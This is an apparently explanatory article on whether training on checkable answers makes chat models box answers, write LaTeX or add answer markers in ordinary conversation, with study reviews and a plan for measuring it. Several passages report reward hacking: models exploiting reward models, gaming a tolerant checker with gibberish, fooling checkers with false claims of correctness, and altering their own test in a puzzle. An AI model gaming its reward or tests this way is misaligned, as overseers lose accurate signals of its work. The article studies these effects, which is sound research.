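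Misplaced boxes explain only part of the drop in scores. Counting those answers as correct raises Qwen3-4B's accuracy across the three tests from 35.6% to 53.7%, still well below its accuracy when asked for a box. Sang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason less well. Their checker compared "Answer:" lines as exact strings, so it may have rejected some correct answers written in a different notation. But notation is unlikely to be the main cause, because scores also fell sharply on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers.

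It isn't clear where this preference came from. Sang and colleagues call the four models base models, but ran them in the "non-thinking" mode of the finished chat versions and describe them as fine-tuned to use boxes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, post-training included reinforcement learning on maths and code followed by more fine-tuning, and the smaller models learned partly from the outputs of larger ones. The preference existed before any training Sang and colleagues might have added, but it may well come from earlier verifiable-reward training.

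Lyu's results are better evidence about models that had only learned to predict text. Those base models boxed nearly all their readable maths answers and about a quarter of their readable quiz answers, though some prompts included instructions to do so. Zeng and colleagues say that Qwen2.5 models can follow instructions before any fine-tuning because their pretraining included a lot of synthetic data. If that data included boxed solutions, the models could have learned the format from it.

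Boxes in a Qwen3 model's homework answers may therefore have little to do with a developer's latest round of maths training. If so, changing that training wouldn't remove them.

### From quiz questions to conversation

The multiple-choice results extend the evidence a little beyond maths, but a quiz question still has much in common with a training problem. It has one right answer, a single letter that fits easily in a box. Lyu's plain prompt also began with an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question, so it identified the task as a test even without requesting a box. An ordinary chat message seldom has any of these features.

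Some of the quiz questions also involved arithmetic. One ARC-Challenge question requires a division to find Anna's speed, while another is about how a tapeworm affects a dog. The overall boxing rates combine both kinds, so they don't show whether most of the increase came from questions that required calculation.

Lyu also included BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, to test non-maths tasks where the model has to write its own answer. Only two comparisons met the study's conditions, and both used the same model pair and prompt. That is too few to show whether the format share is similar on these tasks.

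Testing the same models on ordinary messages would take little computing time. Lyu's main experiment produced about 83,000 replies from twelve models in the equivalent of 29.7 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, putting 1,000 chat messages to all twelve would take a little over four hours. The researcher would have to read the base models' boxed replies carefully, because a box might belong to a maths problem that the model had invented after answering the user.

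## How often these formats appear in ordinary conversation

We know of no published count of how often deployed chatbots box their answers in ordinary conversation. Users have reported individual cases, and developers have described how their models lay out replies. In the reports of unrequested boxes, the user had given the model a calculation or a quiz question. LaTeX and lists appear in more kinds of conversation, but they have more possible causes.

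The closest thing to a count comes from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), in which de la Fuente and Conmy tried to teach a small model to box every answer, as a toy version of a rule that a chatbot should always follow. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 simple arithmetic and algebra problems with boxed answers, going through the set ten times. They then tested it on seven kinds of non-mathematical prompt, including gift ideas, food recommendations, factual questions and technical help. Averaged over three training runs, the model boxed an answer in 10.3% of its replies.

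The 10.3% figure isn't a reliable estimate of a chatbot's rate. It comes from supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions, which tends to change a model more than reinforcement learning does. The training prompts also never asked for a box, which should have made boxes more likely to appear in other replies. Even so, about nine in ten replies had no box. But 150 problems is very little training by commercial standards, so a chatbot's rate could be higher. The figure also includes any replies that would have had a box before training.

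Starting every training response with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" raised the share of non-mathematical replies that the model boxed to 94.5%. In inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues put a similar sentence in the prompt, and it kept a habit from spreading. Here, the model learned to write the sentence itself and then tended to act on it. That explains at most part of the increase, because starting each response with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" also raised the rate, to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that this second sentence may lead the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer, but they don't claim to know.

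Their result may matter for models that reason before they reply, since these models can write down such a rule in their reasoning. One of the user reports describes something very similar.

### Boxed answers

On the feedback site of Kagi, a search company whose assistant offers models from several developers, a user called fxgn complains that Claude always puts answers in a box, "especially when solving maths problems". The example is a calculated chemistry result, −24.8 kJ/mol, which appeared as raw LaTeX because Kagi's chat window did not display it properly. A chemistry textbook might well put a frame around the same result. The word "especially" leaves open whether fxgn had also seen boxes elsewhere.

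A better documented case comes from NVIDIA's developer forum. In the thread *How can I assess general knowledge on a benchmaxxed model?*, a user describes giving Nemotron 3 Nano, one of NVIDIA's open models, 21 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model's instructions were to submit each answer by calling a software tool. It did so for three questions, wrote the answer in a box for three others, and stopped before answering the remaining 15. According to the user's logs, none of the 21 inputs mentioned boxes.

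The thread includes part of the model's reasoning from one of the boxed cases, a question about gamma rays. After working out the physics, the model quoted a nonexistent instruction to conclude "by saying the answer in \boxed{answer_letter}" and then followed it. The user thinks the model learned this from NVIDIA's own testing software. Training prompts that requested boxes could have had the same effect, and nothing in the thread shows which was the cause. The 15 unfinished replies suggest that the user's setup may also have been faulty, but a setup fault is unlikely to have made the model invent an instruction about boxes.

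This is probably the clearest recorded example of a model using a box that nobody had asked for, but it doesn't come from ordinary conversation. The system prompt told the model that it was an expert at solving GPQA Diamond benchmark questions, so it was reasonable for the model to treat the exchange as a test.

Another user, sszymczyk, reported in *Problem with specific output format* that they had asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, to put its multiple-choice answers between ANSWER tags. The model used the tags about half the time and boxed its other answers. Similarly, in Chang and colleagues' experiment, models trained on boxes often didn't use "####" when asked to. However, sszymczyk's prompts were also quiz questions.

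*CoRE* (2026), a paper on training models without answer keys, gave the Qwen2.5-Math models plain maths questions because they box their answers "natively". Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and general-purpose Qwen models needed an explicit instruction to use a box. Without one, they boxed so few answers that their scores were close to zero. *CoRE* used each model's own chat template, the standard text that a program wraps around a user's message. The Qwen2.5-Math template includes a request for a box by default, which may have prompted some of those models' boxed answers.

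Heavy training on checkable problems doesn't guarantee that a model will box its answers either. *HARDMath2* (2025), a set of applied mathematics problems written by students on a graduate course, told models to box their final answers, but DeepSeek-R1 never did. It rarely ran out of space, but it often failed to produce a properly written final expression, so it may have had nothing suitable to box. Gemini 2.5 Pro often marked its answers with other LaTeX commands. Since these models often failed to box maths answers even when told to, they seem unlikely to have boxed their answers in ordinary conversation.

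### "Final Answer" and other markers

The verbal markers are harder to judge because people use them too. A model that ends a reply with "Answer: about seven minutes" might have learned the habit from automatic graders or from quiz books in its training data. Such a reply also displays correctly in any chat window, so few users would think to report it.

Some evidence suggests that models use these markers before reinforcement learning. In *Same Answer, New Box*, when the base models did not box a readable quiz answer, they nearly always wrote it after "the answer is" or "Answer:". Reinforcement learning then moved many of these answers into boxes, so it may have made "Answer:" less common on those questions, which would give that marker a negative leakage rate. The same could happen in conversation, which is a good reason to count each marker separately.

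In Markdown, the simple notation that most chatbots use for headings and bold text, "####" at the start of a line makes a small heading. A search of chat logs for "####" alone would therefore mostly find headings, such as "#### Ingredients" in a recipe, that have nothing to do with GSM8K. A reply that ends with "#### 42" might be using the GSM8K answer format.

Some models also mark answers in ways that a search for the usual markers would miss. *DynaSolidGeo* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, asked vision models to put their answers in `\boxed{}`, but GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking consistently put them between two special tokens that mark the start and end of a box. Software often removes special tokens before it shows a reply, so these tokens might be missing from what users see and from logs of displayed text.

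### LaTeX

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that the latest Claude models use LaTeX by default for mathematical expressions, equations and technical explanations. It provides an instruction that customers can add if they want plain text. A current Claude model that writes a formula in LaTeX is therefore behaving as documented. A leak would have to be something odder, such as LaTeX around a parcel's weight or an oven temperature.

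Many complaints are about formulas that are suited to LaTeX but reach the user in the wrong form. On OpenAI's developer forum, Seb asks what notation a model is using when it gives the area of a circle as `\[ \text{Area} = \pi r^2 \]`. Another user explains that it is LaTeX meant for ChatGPT's own window. Seb was connecting to the model directly from a program, so nothing turned the code into a formula. On the technology forum Hacker News, TobyTheCamel's post *What prompt do you use to get Claude to consistently render LaTeX?* describes such problems "at least once a day" in maths-heavy work and asks how to get Claude to write LaTeX correctly.

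Some users also complain about too little LaTeX. In the thread *Is it possible to enforce gpt-5 to output markdown*, a developer says that the GPT-4 models used to write equations in a form that software could display, whereas GPT-5 writes them as plain text unless told otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, quoted in the forum post *FYI*, partly explains this. When developers connect to GPT-5 directly, it leaves Markdown out of its final answers by default because their applications may not be able to display it. The guide suggests wording for developers who want formatted text and LaTeX formulas.

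GPT-5 reasons before it answers and was presumably trained heavily on checkable problems, yet its direct replies contained less LaTeX than those of earlier models. So even if such training encourages LaTeX, a developer can evidently reverse the effect.

Google appears to have addressed the problem in Gemini 3 Pro's system prompt. A version extracted by users, reproduced on the page *gemini 3 pro*, restricts LaTeX to formal or complex maths and science. It rules out LaTeX in letters, essays, CVs, cooking and weather, and calls for simple quantities to be written as "180°C" or "10%". Google did not publish this text, so it may be incomplete or inaccurate. If it is genuine, the mention of cooking and weather suggests that somebody at Google had seen LaTeX in recipes or forecasts. That would be the best hint so far that mathematical notation has spread into ordinary conversation, but only a hint,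 because companies also write rules against problems they only expect.

### Numbered steps

Lists are the most familiar of the four habits and the hardest to connect with checkers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that earlier Claude models overused bullet points and bold text in chat, and that Fable 5.1 tends towards the opposite. It advises customers to remove old instructions against formatting, since these can now suppress useful lists. It gives no figures and does not distinguish numbered steps from bullets.

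The system prompts for Anthropic's chat product changed at about the same time. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared leaked copies for Fable 5.0 and 5.1. The older prompt required prose answers to simple questions and barred numbered lists from reports and explanations unless the user asked for one. The newer prompt allows lists where the content is complicated enough for them to help, but bars formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats. A user who sees fewer lists after such an update can't tell whether the model or its instructions changed.

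Breunig also argues that the old rule had the side effect of making Fable 5 and Opus 5 write short, curt points, as if for a bulleted list, but pack them into dense paragraphs. If that is right, the models still broke their answers into points and dropped only the list markers, so a program that counted those markers would have shown an improvement. Boxes don't have this problem, because removing the box command leaves just the answer.

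### Why complaints give no rate

Calculating a rate requires the total number of replies, not just the number that use the format. TobyTheCamel's "at least once a day" would be at least 5% for someone who receives 20 replies a day and at least 0.5% for someone who receives 200. TobyTheCamel was also counting replies in which LaTeX failed to display, not all replies that contained it.

A user whose chat window can't display the box command may well report the raw code, but few people would complain to a company about a neat frame around a result. Two products running the same model could therefore receive very different numbers of complaints, depending on whether their software displays the box. Complaints also make boxes look more common than "Final Answer", which always displays properly.

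The reports often omit details such as the exact model. fxgn mentions only "Claude", a name that covers many models with different training, and another participant in the thread asks which one it was. Users usually can't see the system prompt either. A single report can show that a model is capable of a behavior, as the Nemotron logs do, but even several hundred would not show how often it happens.

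A low rate could easily produce a steady supply of complaints. Suppose a chatbot writes a million ordinary replies a day and puts the answer in a box in one of every thousand. Most people would go weeks without seeing a box, but the chatbot would still produce a thousand a day that somebody could post online.

### Which stage of training to blame

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can both teach a model to use LaTeX and numbered steps, even if no automatic grader reads its answers. The model may copy lists from example answers, or learn to write them because judges tend to choose replies that have them. In these cases, the habit may be a reasonable response to what readers like, or to what judges like when they compare two replies.

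Developers were also choosing layouts several months before they began to rely heavily on training with verifiable rewards. In a May 2024 specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) made Markdown and a chatty style the default for interactive use. Developers could set a switch to "false" to get minimal formatting for replies that would go to another program. Chatbots' tendency to use headings and lists can therefore be explained without automatic graders, although later training could have strengthened it.

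Suppose numbered lists appear in 10% of ordinary replies from a raw text predictor, 45% after supervised fine-tuning, 55% after preference training and 57% after verifiable-reward training. The leakage rate is 2 points, the increase from preference training to verifiable-reward training. Someone who compared only the first and last models would find an increase of 47 points and might mistakenly attribute all of it to the checker.

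Boxes are easier to attribute to verifiable-reward training, since a judge would have little reason to prefer a boxed gift suggestion. But they don't prove that this training was responsible either, because de la Fuente and Conmy produced them by training a model to imitate 150 examples. To find out which training stage was responsible, we would need copies of the model from before and after each stage.

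LaTeX falls somewhere in between. We learn almost nothing from seeing it in a physics explanation. It would be much more suspicious in a weather forecast, but even there the cause might be supervised fine-tuning on maths solutions.

### How to make the count

A proper count requires copies of the same model saved just before and just after verifiable-reward training. Outsiders can't get these copies for Claude, GPT or Gemini, but they can for some open models, including Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from between the training stages.

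The two copies should receive the same messages with the same system prompt and chat template. The template is easy to overlook because people rarely see it. Lyu left one pair of models out of the boxing comparison in *Same Answer, New Box* because the trained model's template differed from its base model's. If only one template asked for a box, the count would measure whether the model followed that request. Both copies also need a length limit high enough for them to finish, since a reply could be cut off before the final box.

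The test messages should involve no calculation and request no format. De la Fuente and Conmy's test set is a reasonable model, with 50 prompts each on advice, choices between two options, factual questions, food, gifts, technical help and miscellaneous subjects. Estimating the rate in real use would require a random sample of real messages, excluding those that involve calculation or request a format. Short factual questions should be counted separately, because their answers fit in a box much more easily than a page of advice does.

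A program can then search the raw text for each format. De la Fuente and Conmy counted only boxes with matching brackets and something inside. A more complete detector would also look for the box command without its backslash, which Lyu found in a base model's replies, and for special tokens like those in the GLM models. It would count "####" only when a short answer follows. It should ignore boxes in replies that explain how to write LaTeX and in any new problem the model writes after answering the user.

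Someone has to check the detector's results by hand, because small errors matter when the format is rare. If 1 reply in 1,000 contains a boxed answer and the detector wrongly flags another 1 in 1,000, the measured rate is twice the true one. This is easy to correct by reading every flagged reply, since there should be only a few dozen.

Missed boxes are harder to find. If a person reads 300 unflagged replies and finds no boxes, up to about 1% of unflagged replies could still contain one, which is ten times the rate we might be trying to measure. A better test is to insert boxes, written in as many different ways as possible, into 300 replies and see whether the program finds them. If it finds all 300, it probably misses no more than about 1% of those kinds of boxes, and an error of that size would hardly change the result.

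For models that show their reasoning, that text would be worth saving too, because it may contain an invented instruction, like the one in the Nemotron logs, that helps explain a box in the final reply. But a box that appears only in the reasoning should not count as part of the reply.

### How many replies it would take

Suppose the trained copy writes 3,000 replies and none has a box. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no boxes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

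p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The 95% upper bound is about 0.1%, or one reply in a thousand. When no boxes appear, dividing 3 by the number of replies is a quick way to get this bound. Finding no boxes in a test set of 350 prompts, like de la Fuente and Conmy's, would give an upper bound of about 0.9%. That is enough prompts to detect an effect of ten percentage points, but a test that size could easily miss a rate of one in 500.

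The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, so they should come from 3,000 different prompts. Asking 300 prompts ten times each takes less work, but if a model boxes its answer in one reply to a question about boiling eggs, it will probably do the same in others. A standard correction divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replies per prompt and r is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 replies are equivalent to only about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.55%.

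Measuring leakage takes more replies than this because it compares two rates. If p₁ is the rate before training and p₂ the rate after, the number of replies needed from each copy is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For an increase from 0.1% to 0.3%, the part in square brackets is 0.00399 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 7,800. We would expect about 8 boxed replies from the first copy and 23 from the second.

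| Share before training | Share after training | Replies needed from each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,100 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 30% | 32% | 8,400 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 |

The last two rows are closer to what we might expect for numbered lists. A rise of 2 percentage points is much harder to detect in a common format than in a rare one, because the total varies more by chance. A study big enough for boxes could therefore detect only fairly large changes in lists. The formula is least reliable in the second row, where we would expect only one box from the first copy.

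Giving both copies the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If every prompt that led to a box before training still led to one afterwards, a test that compares the replies prompt by prompt would need about 3,900 prompts instead of 7,800 to detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the boxes appeared on unrelated prompts each time, there would be almost no saving. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so planning for 7,800 would be safer.

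Two copies would then write 15,600 replies. At the average speed of Lyu's experiment, this would take between five and six hours on one graphics processor, though it could take longer if chat replies are longer than quiz answers. Checking by hand would take perhaps a day or two. The time and computing required are therefore not a good explanation for the missing count, at least for small open models.

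Outsiders could also send the same prompts to a commercial chatbot. This would measure the share of replies with each format, which is what matters to users, but not how much of it came from verifiable-reward training. Where the company allows it, testing the model both with and without the company's system prompt would help. A model that puts LaTeX in recipes only when the system prompt is missing still has that tendency, which may appear in products built on the model without similar instructions.

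## What happens when developers train for readers as well

If training on checkable answers puts boxes into chat replies, changing that training should change how many appear. Developers have tried several changes, mostly because their models' output was hard to read or their checkers kept rejecting correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its attempt in unusual detail.

### How DeepSeek made R1 easier to read

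DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from automatic rewards alone. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's responses were hard to read and that its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, but gives no readability score. Skipping the reasoning didn't help readers much, because only a bare final answer followed it.

To produce R1, the company went back to the base model and used four stages of training:

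1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten for human readers.
2. Reinforcement learning with checked answers, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, starting from the base model again, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing, factual questions and translation.
4. More reinforcement learning with checked answers, joined in the last 400 of 1,700 steps by general requests, for which reward models scored helpfulness or harmlessness.

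The table shows scores on IFEval's checkable instructions, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares chat replies, and on the AIME maths competition.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| After stage 1 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| After stage 2 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

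Stage 2 comes closest to a before-and-after test of verifiable-reward training. The IFEval score barely changed and AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points, though ArenaHard, another chat test, fell by 3.8. The model had started from readable examples, and training on checked answers evidently did little harm to its chat. But a model could put boxed answers in a few of every hundred replies without much effect on any of these scores.

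The biggest improvement in chat came in stage 4. DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps because the model tended to exploit the reward model with longer training. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but lower on CNMO 2024, a Chinese maths competition (78.8% against 88.1%). The two models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the lower score to training for readability.

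### What DeepSeek thought readers wanted

The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how DeepSeek prepared the examples for stage 1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek prompted another model to write the reply after the reasoning as a "clear, easy-to-follow, and well-formatted solution". The same prompt requires the key steps in LaTeX and the final answer in `\boxed{}`.

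DeepSeek used a sample response to the question "How much is 5+4?" to get concise, well-structured answers to simple problems. The response starts with the number 5 in Step 1 and adds 4 in Step 2. It then shows the sum as a LaTeX equation, followed by the words "Final Answer" and a boxed 9. This format contains all four of the habits that might come from automatic graders.

A box in one of R1's homework answers may therefore come from an example that DeepSeek prepared for readers. The company may have thought that people like boxed answers, or kept the box because its checker would need one in the next stage. DeepSeek doesn't give its reason in the supplement.

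The examples for stage 3 varied more in format. A maths reply ends with a box, a programming reply has headings and numbered lists, and a short poem about tentacles has no special formatting. Examples like the poem could teach a model to leave boxes out of ordinary conversation. General requests made up 22% of the examples, compared with 49% for maths, but DeepSeek didn't test how this balance affected formatting.

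R1's separate reasoning section also hides some formatting from readers. In the maths example, the reasoning ends with "Final Answer" and a box, while the reply has only the box. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the reply, so it did not directly train R1 to drop such markers from its reasoning.

To measure language mixing, DeepSeek trained a 7B model with and without a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. Mixing gradually increased without the reward, while the model trained with it stayed consistent and did about as well at maths but slightly worse at coding. A reward aimed at readers can therefore correct a habit that a correctness reward does not, though nothing in this one would discourage putting answers in a box.

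Making the fine-tuning data took only 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together. This figure excludes the annotators' work.

### Checkers that accept more kinds of answer

A developer can also stop rewarding the format. Zeng and colleagues' −1 penalty for ignoring the required format, which led to the collapse of a Llama model's training, shows why this might help. In the coffee problem, three of the four answers in boxes are right, as are three of the four without boxes. If a right answer in a box scores 1, a wrong answer in a box scores 0, and any answer without a box scores −1, the mean reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.93. A right answer without a box then has an advantage of −0.94, while a wrong answer in a box has an advantage of +0.13. Training encourages boxed wrong answers until boxed right answers outnumber the responses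 without a box.

Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the beginning, but with the penalty it later became less accurate and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues therefore rewarded only correctness in their main runs. In *Same Answer, New Box*, their version of Qwen2.5-7B still often boxed quiz answers without being asked, so the habit can evidently grow without a separate format reward.

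A checker that recognises more forms of an answer could remove more of the pressure. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested checkers on responses that GPT-4o had labelled right or wrong (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025). Rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the right ones from a strong reasoning model. Such checkers can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example.

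Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid checker, in which a small language model rechecks any answer that the rules reject. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths tests when trained with this checker, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone. Training with the hybrid checker took 25.7% longer.

They next fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better, and it did improve on labelled examples. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained had learned to exploit this more tolerant checker by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. These answers were even less useful to a reader than a boxed one. The reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply.

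A checker called xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, did not have this problem. Huang and colleagues separately added misleading openings to wrong answers, such as assurances that the answer was correct. These openings fooled their fine-tuned checker 35.0% of the time and the larger version of xVerify 0.2% of the time.

These results measure accuracy and cheating, so they don't show whether the models boxed fewer answers. A checker can accept many notations and still look for the answer in only one place. Even a fully tolerant checker doesn't penalise the box, so a model that already uses one might well keep using it. The best evidence that tolerance helps is still Chang and colleagues' finding that strict scores rose far less when the reward didn't require the marker.

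Some recent training still uses strict formats. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a November paper on visual reasoning, describes a format reward of 1 for any response with reasoning tags followed by a box, even if the box is empty. In *ARS-VLM* (2026), also from November, a training response without a closed box scores 0. The program that tests the finished models also accepts an answer after "Final answer:" or "The answer is". This program would be easy to use in training, but it might sometimes reward a number that happens to be right in unfinished working, because it also accepts a number standing alone near the end.

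### Varying the requested format

In Chang and colleagues' runs, a model earned no more reward by boxing on request than by always boxing. It would earn more if the training prompts asked for different formats. Suppose half the prompts ask for a box and half for a plain sentence, and the checker accepts only the requested form. A model that solves 80% of the problems would earn an average reward of 0.8 by following the requests, but only 0.4 by boxing everything.

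Nobody seems to have published a training run that varies answer markers in this way and then tests the model in ordinary chat. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), which studies how models respond to different personas in the system prompt, notes that research on verifiable rewards has paid comparatively little attention to such changes. *ARS-VLM* accepts the final equation in its arithmetic puzzles in either a box or answer tags, so it favours neither marker but still requires one. Valid syntax earns 0.1, and hitting the target number earns another 0.9.

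Varied prompts have drawbacks too. Reliably checking an answer written as a plain sentence may require a language model, with the risks that Huang and colleagues found. Zeng and colleagues also saw in early experiments that complex prompts often made training unstable for models that were poor at following instructions, so they gave some models simpler prompts that didn't mention a box.

Asking for the same format every time is easier, and it should help if requests work like inoculation prompts, but results so far are mixed. Training prompts that asked for a box seem to have limited the habit of boxing answers to similar requests in Zeng and colleagues' Mistral-Small-24B, but not in their Qwen2.5-7B. Even the Mistral model still uses the format.

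### Training on ordinary requests

Reinforcement learning can include ordinary chat. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used 7,500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. The model reasoned before replying, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the reply. There was no answer key, so no program had to find a final answer in the reply.

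They first fine-tuned the models on responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written to 6,000 other prompts. They also trained matching versions that replied without reasoning. The table shows the average score on three chat tests, and separate scores on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and MMLU-Redux, which tests general knowledge.

| Model | Chat | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
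| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 10.1 | 23.8 | 70.0 |
| Trained on chat, no reasoning | 35.8 | 21.1 | 71.7 |
| Trained on chat, with reasoning | 44.0 | 22.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 23.1 | 28.2 | 75.4 |
| Trained on chat, no reasoning | 31.8 | 17.0 | 73.1 |
| Trained on chat, with reasoning | 39.2 | 20.1 | 71.5 |

Both models got much better at chat, but Qwen got worse at following instructions. Most of that loss came from fine-tuning on Gemini's responses, after which the reasoning version scored 21.8 on IFBench. Such a model might therefore be less likely than before to leave out the box when a user asks, even if its replies are more pleasant.

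Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with others that had learned to reason from maths problems. The maths-trained models scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing, and a large gap remained even after further reinforcement learning. This shows that reasoning learned on maths doesn't automatically improve chat, but the scores don't separate formatting from content.

Training for readers as well could discourage boxed answers in chat, whereas a maths checker that accepts other formats only stops rewarding them. If someone asks for a meal plan and the reply ends in a box, a reward model that scores plain text higher will penalise it. Odd formatting could still survive in the reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies with headings and bullet points, the model being trained will learn to write more of those.

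In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the reward model with rules, which makes the preferences easier to see. For each request, they extract keywords from reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini and generate small programs that check features such as length and Markdown formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

Suppose the reference keywords for boiling an egg are "boil", "seven minutes" and "cold water", in that order. A reply that contains only the first and last gets a content score of 2/3. If the reply has the right length but lacks the expected headings, its style score is 1/2 when the two style checks carry equal weight. The total reward is the average of the two scores, about 0.58.

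On five tests of open-ended requests, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average from 41.0 to 46.4, compared with 44.5 for training with a reward model. It used only 0.71% more compute than training with random rewards. But it explicitly rewards the model for copying GPT-4o-mini's layout, so a heading learned this way would be another format made for an automatic checker, in this case one that scores chat.

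### Rewarding replies that look human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, added a reward for resembling example responses, usually human ones. As the model trains, a second model called a discriminator learns to tell its responses from the examples. The reward for each response is

reward = correctness (1 or 0) × discriminator's probability that the response is an example

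A right answer that the discriminator thinks is 80% likely to be human earns 0.8, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty programs with human corrections. When trained with the ordinary correctness reward, the model rewrote whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. With the combined reward, it made small edits like those of human programmers, and its accuracy still rose from 50% to 65%.

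The researchers also trained a Llama model to write stories, using a judge model instead of a checker. After training for the judge alone, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The combined reward kept the tone and style closer to human writing, and the share of stories that a judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training for the judge alone raised that share slightly more.

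The discriminator reacts to anything the model does more often than the examples do, which could include boxing its answers. If it were perfect and could see only whether a reply had a box, it would give each kind of reply the probability

share among the examples / (share among the examples + share among the model's replies)

If people box 1% of chat replies and the model boxes 30%, a boxed reply would score 0.01/0.31, or about 0.03, and an unboxed one would score 0.99/1.69, or about 0.59. Training would strongly discourage boxing until the model did it as rarely as people do.

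The same calculation gives the opposite result for competition maths. Every worked solution in the MATH dataset has a box, so if a developer used those solutions as the examples, a right answer without a box would get a probability of 0. Whether this method removes the box depends on which human writing the developer chooses, particularly whether it comes from ordinary conversation.

The result also depends on what the discriminator is given. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated sharply during training. They got better results with short summaries of plot, style and tone, but a summary might well leave out a boxed answer. In the programming task, they removed the reasoning before passing the response to the discriminator, so odd habits could survive in the reasoning too.

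In the arithmetic puzzle where a model can cheat by changing its own test, the combined reward cut cheating to 1%, while ordinary training left it above 96%, even with a KL penalty. The examples in this task came from another language model, and a tenth of them contained the cheat, so examples don't have to be perfect or even written by humans. The method needs a fair number of examples, and Damani and colleagues say they reduced its instability but did not eliminate it.

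### Boxes before and after the change

None of these studies reports how often answer markers appeared in ordinary chat before and after its change to training. They measured accuracy, judges' preferences, language mixing, the size of edits and other things that could improve even if answer markers stayed just as common.

Zeng and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B would be a good model for a direct test because it already boxes quiz answers without being asked. Researchers could train one copy with Bhaskar and colleagues' chat prompts and reward model, and continue training another on maths with a checker that accepts answers in plain sentences. If boxes in chat became rarer only in the first copy, the preference reward was probably the cause. If they became rarer in both, the habit may fade once boxes no longer earn extra reward, and developers could do without another grader.

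## Whether models have learned to address graders

A change to training might remove boxes from chat replies without revealing why the model wrote them. The same boxed "7 minutes" in reply to the egg question could have three explanations. The model may have a general habit of boxing short answers, it may have learned that certain prompts call for a box, or it may represent a grader as its reader and put the answer where it expects the grader to look.

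A model trained by a grader has not necessarily learned to address graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper notes that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing its grader, much as people can speak grammatically without thinking about a grammar teacher.

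### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when a tester changes what the prompt says about the reader or the task.

| Change to the egg question | If boxing is a habit | If certain prompts call for a box | If the model writes for a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "I'll read your reply to my grandmother" | About as many boxes | Somewhat fewer, because the prompt looks less like a test question | Far fewer |
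| Adds "Nobody will grade this" | About as many | About as many, or more, because talk of grading usually goes with tests | Far fewer |
| Asks for advice with no single right answer | Some boxes, perhaps around a recommendation | Hardly any | Few boxes, but more of whatever a judge of advice might reward |

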